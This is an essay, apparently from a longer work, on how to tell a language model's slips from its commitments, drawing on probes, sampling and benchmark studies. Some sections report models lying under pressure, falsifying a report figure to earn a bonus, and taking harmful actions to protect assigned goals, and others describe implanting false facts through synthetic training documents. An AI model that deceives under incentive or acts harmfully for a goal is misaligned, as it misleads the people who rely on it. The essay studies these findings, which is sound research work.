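The models' written reasoning suggests why. When there was no context, the models rejected the sentence in 70% of the reasoning traces by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. In the traces they examined, Zheng and colleagues found no case of a model using Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached its answer, but the mismatch between the two sets of answers is evidence that doesn't depend on the traces.

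The study shows that a model can apply the rules for talking about belief without keeping track of what a speaker believes, which matters when the speaker is the model itself. It doesn't show that models lack beliefs or can't assert, since all the questions were about Robin, and many people who notice that a sentence is absurd couldn't explain why either.

### Unlucky draws

If an output departs from what a model represents, the simplest explanation is that the sampling procedure drew an improbable token. The operator of Lena's assistant can check this in the system's records, which have no equivalent for a person. If "noon" had a recorded probability of 0.02 when it was drawn, the improbable draw explains most of the error.

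But many factual errors occur without a random draw. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined wrong answers that models gave to short factual questions under greedy decoding. The nine instruction-tuned models had given a combined probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that could begin the right answer in 16% to 47% of these cases, and the share was larger in larger models. The paper calls such errors "commitment failures", using "commitment" to mean the selection of a wrong answer at that step rather than a stable tendency.

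In one example, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of about 0.50 to tokens that could begin it, split among "Saint", "St" and "C". The single token "Mos", which began a wrong answer, had a probability of 0.31, so greedy decoding chose it. The error came from always choosing the most probable token rather than from an unlucky draw, since random sampling at a temperature of 1 would have begun the right answer about half the time.

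The figure of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the models had the right answer available. In about 80% of these cases, the first token matched the right answer but the rest didn't, as when a model answers "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith". The cases in which the first token was wrong made up only about 3% to 10% of all errors.

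### Stored answers that don't come out

A model may also have the right answer stored but fail to produce it, no matter how often it is asked. To look for such cases, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every right answer with every plausible wrong one and defines the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score.

The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model gives to tokens, or internal, based on its activations. For an internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using these activations.

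One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Ranking by probability put the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

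Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best outside score did, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts, so repeated asking did not expose the error.

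Gekhman and colleagues compare this to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. These comparisons may not hold, because a probe can find information that the model never uses in answering questions. The right answer would then be present in the activations even though the model is not disposed to rely on it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid this problem by looking only at what models write. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model usually supplied it when given the passage that led up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question about it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four further questions correctly. Two of these followed Wikipedia's order, such as where the band Oasis played its first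 gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest of the 13 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. These models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned. Models generally did worse on the reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. This suggests that they had stored the connection but had difficulty retrieving it.

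Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as known only after success on all four questions. The opening of a Wikipedia article is also a strong hint. The results when models reasoned before answering are more convincing evidence. Among models built for reasoning, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts that they hadn't encoded. If reasoning only helped models guess better, the difference should have been smaller, although a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack related facts to reason from.

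A much smaller hint can help too. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the right answer and let the model finish it. Across 16 open-weight models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token made the answers worse.

The right first token might simply give the answer away. If someone asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and adds that it starts with "P", many people will say "Paris" without having known. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. If the right token were only a hint, the model should have been equally confident in continuing from either. Four models were more confident after the right token on 60%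 to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is modest evidence that the models had stored the answers, and hints could still explain many of the corrections.

Without help from the experimenters, the models couldn't use this preference to correct themselves. When Sok and colleagues had one model compare many possible first characters, it was usually more confident in its own wrong beginning than in the right one.

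### Early words that later text supports

Every token the procedure picks becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. If it picks "noon" early, the assistant may go on to advise Lena to order a taxi for half past nine. Inferences like this would be good evidence against misspeaking in a person, and some evidence of a belief, but in a model they may only show that the later text fits the earlier text.

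The comparison by Sok and colleagues shows how much one token can change an answer. They used questions for which the right beginning was not among the model's likely first tokens. When they supplied a wrong beginning, the four models changed their original answer on 63% to 89% of questions, and most of the new answers were of the right type. For instance, a model given the start of "London" would tend to name a city rather than produce nonsense. The Lund participants did something similar when they gave reasons for opinions that experimenters had planted.

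Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied what a model does after giving a wrong answer. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it correctly answers "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, put each one back after its question, and let the model continue writing.

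The three main models in the study seldom retracted their wrong answers, doing so between about 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. Llama 3.1 8B usually stopped writing as soon as it had answered, but the other two usually continued without retracting anything.

Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to one set of questions, then applied them just after the model had answered an unrelated question. The probes were poor at predicting whether the answer was correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia call the state that the probes detect the model's "momentary belief". It often conflicted with what the model said when they asked about the facts separately.

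They also changed this state directly. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for wrong answers made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones. Pushing the activations the other way almost eliminated retractions.

This result bears on the dispute between Silins and Zimmerman because an experimenter can return a model to the moment just after its answer and change one thing, which nobody can do with a traveller. In Yang and Jia's cases, the wrong answer came with an internal state that affected what the model did next. That looks more like the brief belief Zimmerman describes than like a judgment without belief. But the state controlled only whether the model stood by its answer. It is still unclear whether it would also affect the model's planning, as a belief about a flight should affect a traveller's.

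Yang and Jia left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often retract claims along the way with phrases such as "Wait, no". The low retraction rates in their study therefore don't apply to most of the leading systems of 2026. Training can also change the rates. When they fine-tuned models to retract wrong answers and keep right ones, the models did so more accurately, and the internal state matched the facts more closely.

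These explanations can overlap. Sampling may happen to produce the early wrong word, and the text that follows may then make the error look like a settled view.

### Why "I misspoke" explains little

If Lena points out the mistake, the assistant may reply, "Sorry, I misspoke. Your flight leaves at 1 p.m." The correction is useful if it is right, but the explanation is much less useful. People commonly write "I misspoke" after an error, and models learn from what people write, so the model would produce the phrase after very different failures. It may have had the right time available but sampled the wrong one by chance, or it may have misread the booking and settled on 1 p.m. only when Lena objected. As with a person's assertions, the words are evidence for one cause only if they are more likely under that cause than under the others.

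We also have no special reason to expect the model to identify the cause correctly. The random number used to select "noon" isn't part of the conversation. Traces of the original probabilities may remain in the model's internal activations, but the model can produce a fluent apology using only the text of the conversation.

The experiments with Robin give another reason for caution about treating a model as an authority on its own slips. Two of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested were inconsistent about another person's slip. In one of the 12 situations, Robin was exhausted and had meant to say a different sentence. Both models judged that she might say the Moorean sentence there as a slip, but rejected it when they had to judge whether what she said made sense.

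The steering results support the same conclusion. Yang and Jia made models retract correct answers by changing their internal state, so a retraction shows only that the model now treats the answer as wrong, not that the answer was wrong or how it came about.

An experimenter could test the model's explanation by writing "noon" into the assistant's part of the conversation when the model had never produced it. If the model says "I misspoke" as often about planted words as about its own, the phrase is not evidence of what caused the error. Until someone runs that test, a record of the token probabilities is better evidence than the model's explanation.

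### When "performance error" is only an excuse

The distinction between competence and performance appeals to anyone defending a model, because it can be used to excuse any error. If the model gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, its developer can say that it knows the right dose but failed to produce it, and can say the same after every later failure. Critics can likewise dismiss every correct answer as luck. Calling an error a performance error is informative about the model only if some result would count against the claim.

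Linguists would not call "the keys is" a slip if the speaker always said it. The cases that Gekhman and colleagues describe are harder to classify, because a model that never produces the right answer in 1,000 attempts shows no sign of the competence in its ordinary behavior. A probe may still find the answer inside the model, which is useful to anyone trying to improve it. But someone who asked the model who makes the Volvo B58 would be right to say that, for their purposes, it doesn't know.

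If we applied the term "performance error" to models without identifying a lapse, it would cover every invented fact, including guesses. It is safer to reserve the term for cases where independent evidence suggests the model has a commitment that its output departs from, and to call the rest guesses.

The label becomes testable when someone says in advance which failure they suspect and what should happen when they remove its cause. The rival explanations make different predictions:

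| Explanation | New attempts | Reasoning before answering | Related tasks in other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Mostly right | Mostly right | Fit the right answer |
| Stored answer that doesn't come out | Wrong again | Often right | Sometimes fit the right answer |
| Early wrong word | Right when the answer begins differently | Usually right | Fit the right answer |
| Commitment to the wrong answer | Wrong again | Usually still wrong | Fit the wrong answer |
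| No stored answer | Wrong in varying ways | Little better | Show no pattern |

A control is essential because some kinds of help would improve almost any answer. Calderon and colleagues can compare the effect of reasoning on facts the model has encoded with its effect on facts it hasn't. For Sok and colleagues, the wrong first tokens serve as the control. If the same help had worked equally well when there was no sign that the model had the answer, its success would not have been evidence of a retrieval failure.

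The operator of Lena's assistant can predict that if "noon" is a one-in-ten slip, 20 new conversations with the same booking and settings should produce it about twice. If it appears in ten or more, the operator should stop calling it a slip, because a one-in-ten slip would appear that often in fewer than one in 100,000 such sets of 20.

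## Estimating a language model's commitments from many answers

The operator of Lena's assistant can learn from twenty new conversations how often it answers "noon", but not whether it would order her taxi for a 1 p.m. flight or stick to 1 p.m. if she objected. A commitment is a tendency that holds across prompts and tasks, so estimating one requires many kinds of answers, including some to questions that never mention the claim.

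### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose a company that makes smart ovens wants to know whether a model is committed to the claim that cakes normally bake at 350°F. Its engineers could do the following:

1. Fix the proposition and the entity. The engineers write down the exact claim and which answers would count for or against it. They also record the model version, the settings and the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model. This step excludes no explanation by itself, but it stops them from deciding afterwards that an awkward answer concerned a different claim or came from a persona.
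2. Sample repeatedly. They ask the same question in new conversations. If all 20 answers say 350°F, they can be 95% confident that other answers come up less than 14% of the time. Getting that figure below 1% takes about 300 matching answers. Repetition can exclude an unlucky draw, but not an error that the wording produces every time.
3. Reword the question. They ask what temperature a cake needs, and whether 350°F is too low. They also swap the order of any options, because several models that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) strongly favored one position. Consistent answers exclude dependence on one wording, but the model may still be reciting a fact that it never uses.
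4. Change the task. They ask for a recipe, or for code that sets the oven's cake program, without mentioning a temperature. If 350°F turns up there, the model isn't just reciting. It may still be following an instruction to treat the claim as true.
5. Apply pressure. They object to the answer, or give the model a reason to recommend 450°F in an advertisement. If it keeps to 350°F, a tendency to agree with the user doesn't explain its earlier answers. If it gives way, it may have had only a weak commitment, or it may have said something that conflicts with a strong one.
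6. Compare with decisions. They ask whether a bakery should buy an oven that can't go above 400°F. A fitting choice makes it less likely that the claim affects only what the model says about temperatures. A choice that doesn't fit is harder to interpret, because decisions also depend on goals.
7. Check internal evidence. If they can see the model's activations, they use a probe to test whether the model represents the claim as true. This may reveal a commitment that its answers conceal, provided that the probe reads something the model relies on.

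Pressure comes after repetition and rewording because a changed answer means little until the engineers know how much the answers vary without pressure.

### Answers under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what 30 models said under pressure with what they said when asked neutrally. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model an incentive to state something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also asked the model about the same matter neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, indirectly with two further questions.

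If the neutral answers conflict, or the model answers that it doesn't know, Ren and colleagues record "no belief". If the neutral answers agree and the pressured answer contradicts them, they record a lie. This separates honesty from accuracy, so a model that always puts the poverty rate at 4%, with or without pressure, counts as honest even though the figure is wrong.

Lie rates for ten prominent models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. A model's accuracy on factual questions is therefore poor evidence that it will state those facts when it has an incentive not to.

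The benchmark can't fully distinguish a lie from a performance error. Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately, so a false answer might instead be a lapse caused by a long, distracting prompt. An experimenter could check by removing the incentive to lie and keeping the rest of the scenario. If the false answer persists, the incentive didn't cause it.

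After removing the pressure, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This supports the labels, but the model could have concluded that it had lied by rereading its earlier answer and recognizing that it was false.

They also left out prompts that claimed to offer new evidence. A model that changes its answer after reading "A new study shows that the rate was 4%" may be responding sensibly. Putting pressure on a model tests its commitment only if the prompt gives it no good reason to change that commitment.

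### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

In most tests, researchers have to guess what a model is committed to. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this by implanting false facts in models. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 facts, including the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F.

They used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, edits to selected parts of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with ordinary web text. The synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, treated the fact as true.

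To test whether the model used the false fact, researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models with the prompt or trained on the documents usually gave answers that fitted the false fact, but editing the weights worked poorly.

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models. They told each one that its training had included something false and to answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the document-trained models usually kept it unless it was blatantly false.

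A prompted model could therefore pass the first four steps of the oven company's procedure and fail the fifth. Slocum and colleagues conclude that such a model never genuinely believed the fact. The system prompt may instead have created a commitment within the conversation, which the challenge then removed. Either way, the underlying model's commitment to 350°F seems to have survived.

Some implanted facts had mixed effects. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Someone who gave the model only one of these tasks would have misjudged it. As with Ben's attitude to the closed bridge, we can best describe the model's state by saying what it does in each situation.

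Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in another model, Qwen3-32B, and tried four ways of making it reason more. None consistently weakened its commitment to those facts. When the model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely reversed it. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a stored fact, but an answer the model keeps after reasoning may still be false.

The internal evidence was also mixed. A standard truth probe classed most of the implanted facts as true, including the ones given in prompts, which the models easily gave up. So the probe's classification of a claim didn't predict whether a model would defend it.

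A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, succeeded for most facts but not for the most plausible ones from the synthetic documents. Even where it succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the fact. The probe may instead have picked up traces of the documents' wording, which included more words suggesting surprise than ordinary web text does.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

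Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief could explain many different answers about the same case. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

The model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, with answers given as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 used three equivalent framings. For example, the model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise, or told to treat a missed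 case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. In all three framings, saying yes gives the best average result when the probability is above 20%.

Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, it says:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The numbers α and β can differ between questions, but β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together they set the threshold, the value of z at which both answers are equally likely. The larger β is, the more sharply the probability of "yes" changes around that threshold.

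Suppose the threshold is 20%. The equation gives these chances of a decision to screen:

| Hidden degree of belief | If β = 3 | If β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 83% | 57% |

A language model's stated probabilities vary around a hidden number, z, and its ratings on the verbal scale follow an equation like the one for decisions. Smolin and Wilder assume that the 16 answers are independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything the answers have in common.

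They fitted the equations on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. Their main score was the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 50% by chance.

For the strongest models, the score was about 80% to 95%, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. The strongest models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations to two framings, or two domains, and tested them on the third. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

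In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. Weaker models stated less informative probabilities, and their answers changed with framing. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one.

Smolin and Wilder's branching test also shows how much the models' beliefs changed during reasoning. Two models wrote five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then gave five separate probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation among answers to the same case came from differences between the passages. Answers that followed the same passage also predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages.

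Averaging answers over many new conversations can miss a commitment that formed in one of them. Before calling an answer a performance error, an assistant's operator should compare it with other answers that continue from the same reasoning.

Smolin and Wilder's method could help find slips, though they didn't design it for that purpose. Suppose 15 answers about a patient point to a 4% chance of kidney disease, while the sixteenth recommends screening under a rule that requires a 33% chance. If the model's decisions usually follow its degree of belief closely, the last answer is probably a slip. If they follow it only loosely, as in the right-hand column of the table, the last answer isn't very surprising.

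The method covers only yes-or-no facts and one-off decisions. It also needs hundreds of comparable cases, so the oven company couldn't apply it to a single claim about cakes. A model that misreads a patient's record the same way every time will also have a consistent z. A good fit shows that one number summarizes the answers, but it doesn't show that the model computes such a number.

### What a probe must show

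Researchers can use a probe to look for that number, or something like it, inside the model. But a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting something that only correlates with truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation works like a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

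The first requirement is accuracy. The probe should mostly class true statements as true on questions the model should be able to answer. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the probe might be detecting whether a statement is easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that a probe from 2023 was over 80% accurate on simple statements but only 40% to 60% accurate when the test included negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

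The representation should also be coherent. If the probe indicates that the model accepts "The cup is to the right of the dog", it should give the same result for "The dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite result for a denial of either. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most people believe about simple facts can be coherent.

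The third criterion, uniformity, requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. A probe that works for cities but fails for numbers can't be trusted on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this partly as a practical requirement, because a model might track truth differently in each subject, but its beliefs would then be hard to measure.

Finally, the model must use the representation as a belief. Suppose it recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers find the state that seems to represent "Umbrellas keep people dry" as true, and push it towards false. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using this state to decide.

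Some representations don't reliably meet this last criterion. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) found that probes could read from AI agents' activations which action would lead to a better outcome, though the agents didn't reliably choose it. Those probes read information about payoffs rather than truth, but a truth probe could mislead in the same way. If a probe finds 350°F represented in a model that always programs ovens for 450°F, the company shouldn't rely on the probe.

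Researchers can also test the probe on the model's errors. Most probes are trained on statements that people have labeled true or false, so a probe may just reproduce those labels. If a model consistently asserts a false claim and acts as if it were true, a belief probe should class that claim as accepted. Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts are useful for this test because the model should accept the false answer if the training worked.

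### Stability among other propositions

Two claims can have the same probability on their own but differ in how well they hold up when considered with other claims. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures this with a probe that gives each statement three probabilities, for "true", "false" and "neither". The model counts as believing a statement if "true" gets the highest probability, suspending judgment if "neither" does, and rejecting the statement if "false" does.

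The threshold for belief, t, is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that a model believes. It can be as low as a third, because there are three options. The stability of a believed proposition P is then:

γ(P) = number of propositions x for which P(P given x) > t ÷ number of propositions x considered

The propositions considered are all those, other than P itself, that the model doesn't reject. They include statements on which it suspends judgment.

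Suppose that a model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.90 each, and that the threshold is 0.60. Each claim is tested against ten other propositions that the model doesn't reject. The Paris claim stays above 0.60 given each of its ten, so its stability is 1. The Oslo claim stays above 0.60 given seven of its ten, but falls to 0.20 given "Oslo is in Sweden", to 0.45 given "Oslo and Stockholm are in the same country", and to 0.58 given a statement about an invented city. Its stability is therefore 0.7.

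The measure adapts a stricter theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, in which a single failure makes a belief unstable. Counting failures distinguishes a belief that fails once from one that fails almost every time. But the count doesn't reflect the size of each failure, so 0.58 counts against the Oslo claim as much as 0.20.

To estimate the probability of P given x, Dies and colleagues wrote the sentence "Given x, P" and applied another probe to it. They did this for 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged stability for each model, and the median of these averages was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs.

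A claim's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same claims also tended to be unusually stable for their probability across different models. But Dies and colleagues tested the models on the same sentences with the same kind of probe, so this consistency might come from the sentences or the measurement.

They also tested whether stability predicts how models respond to pressure. They paired claims with similar probabilities but different stability, and had each model judge both claims true or false. They then objected three times, with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each objection, they recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer had moved in either direction.

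In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the less stable claims moved more on average. The differences were small, with domain medians of 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, was entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. This is modest evidence that stability provides information beyond probability, but it isn't strong enough to predict whether a model will defend a particular claim.

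The size of the scores depends heavily on the method. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked claims similarly but gave scores much closer to 1. One alternative probe mostly reproduced the results, while another did so less well. A difference between two models' scores, such as 0.88 and 0.71, therefore means little unless the same kind of probe and the same method produced both.

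It is also unclear how much the scores reflect relations between beliefs. The medical score means that nearly three in ten of the other statements typically push a belief below the threshold, although most facts about one drug have no bearing on another. The training labels for "Given x, P" depend only on whether x and P are each true, false or neither, not on whether x is relevant to P. When x is false, the label is "neither", so a low score may partly reflect the model's low confidence that x is true rather than any conflict between x and P.

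High stability isn't always good. A model is stable if it keeps a true belief against pointless objections, but also if it keeps a false belief whatever it learns.

### Stated values and choices

Experimenters can check a model's answer about the poverty rate by looking up the figure, but they can't look up whether the model puts honesty above a bonus. They can only compare its answers about its values with one another and with its choices. A mismatch shows that the model is inconsistent, but not which answer or choice, if any, reflects its commitment.

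Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, made this comparison with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency wait, which is 38 minutes. A figure under 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts when asked to act as Dana.

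In the scenarios that passed a screening test, this model acted against its own judgment about one time in five, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap. Reblitz-Richardson detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another organization trained from the same original Llama weights. The gap therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text.

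The models reasoned before judging what Dana should do, but when choosing as Dana they answered immediately with a single letter. Haste could explain part of the gap between judgment and choice. But the versions without pressure had the same difference in format, so haste alone doesn't explain why the gap widened under pressure. When the two models that showed a gap reasoned about the stakes before choosing, their choices moved back towards their judgments. A choice that reasoning corrects looks something like a lapse, while one that persists after reasoning is more like Juliet's grading.

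Reasoning didn't always lead to better choices, though. In a separate set of scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule.

How a model makes its choice also affects what it chooses, so its answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what it will do as an agent. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found that the same conflict led to more harmful actions when models acted through a software tool than when they picked from stated options. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behavior widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents.

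Models and people have a similar gap between the values they report and those they show in scenarios. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the correlation between the two averaged 0.32 for models and was 0.41 for people.

Some studies start from choices instead. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out, or at least begin, the one they chose. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would pick such a question only about one time in seven, based on the estimated effect. Asking a model whether it gives honest answers could miss this, because the model avoids the question before there is an answer to check.

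The choice is more than hypothetical because the model has to do the task it picks. But a person who picks a dull task has to put up with it, and it is unclear whether a model does in any comparable sense. Wang and colleagues avoid this question by defining preferences as stable dispositions to choose.

Games can also reveal what a questionnaire misses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used these estimates to predict how the models would play games. In every game, the models gained more for themselves than predicted.

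A language model may explain its choices badly even when they are predictable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them. A simple statistical model based on earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. But the feature the language models named as most important matched the statistical model's only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from the statistical model, which got about a fifth of the choices wrong. Still, previous choices seem a better guide to the next choice than the reasons a language model gives.

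A model can make inconsistent choices and still have settled values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that such choices may come from several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. No single scale fits that pattern, although every choice follows a consistent ranking. A method that uses one hidden number, like Smolin and Wilder's, would miss this structure in questions of value.

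### Reports about internal states

A model may also say that it feels confident, dislikes a task or has noticed something odd in its own processing. Researchers usually have nothing outside the model to check these claims against. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' accounts of how they would behave were mostly generic, reflecting a theory of how AI systems behave rather than knowledge of the particular model.

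Researchers can check a model's reports about its internal state by creating that state themselves. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered the computations of eight models and asked the models to report the change. The models' reports were no better than guessing, while probes detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one test and 75% in another, against 50% by chance. A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly, so the test could detect successful reports.

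*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) had a similar result with a planted state associated with pain. The state altered a model's behavior, and researchers could read it from the activations. But the model didn't report it more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. So a model's denial that it is in some state is weak evidence that it isn't.

A correct report may not come from introspection. For example, a model could infer from the strangeness of its last few sentences that someone had interfered with it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore counts a report as introspective only if the internal state causes it directly, not through text the model has already written. The report must also come from a representation of the state, rather than translate the state directly into words.

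A model can acquire a commitment before it can report it. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned a new behavior much earlier in training than they learned to describe it accurately. An interviewer who asked about the behavior between those two points would have got the wrong answer, even though the model already behaved consistently.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied models' choices instead of their reports. They planted a positive or negative state while a model dealt with one of two otherwise meaningless "zones", removed the state, and then let the model choose between the zones. In seven models, the planted state influenced the choice, even when the visible text was identical. This shows that such states can affect later behavior, but not that they feel like anything.

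In these experiments, researchers know the correct answer only for states they planted themselves. If Lena's assistant says it is "fairly sure" her flight leaves at 1 p.m., its operator has no planted state to compare with this report. The operator can still check how often the assistant is right when it says "fairly sure", and whether it rechecks the booking before ordering her taxi.
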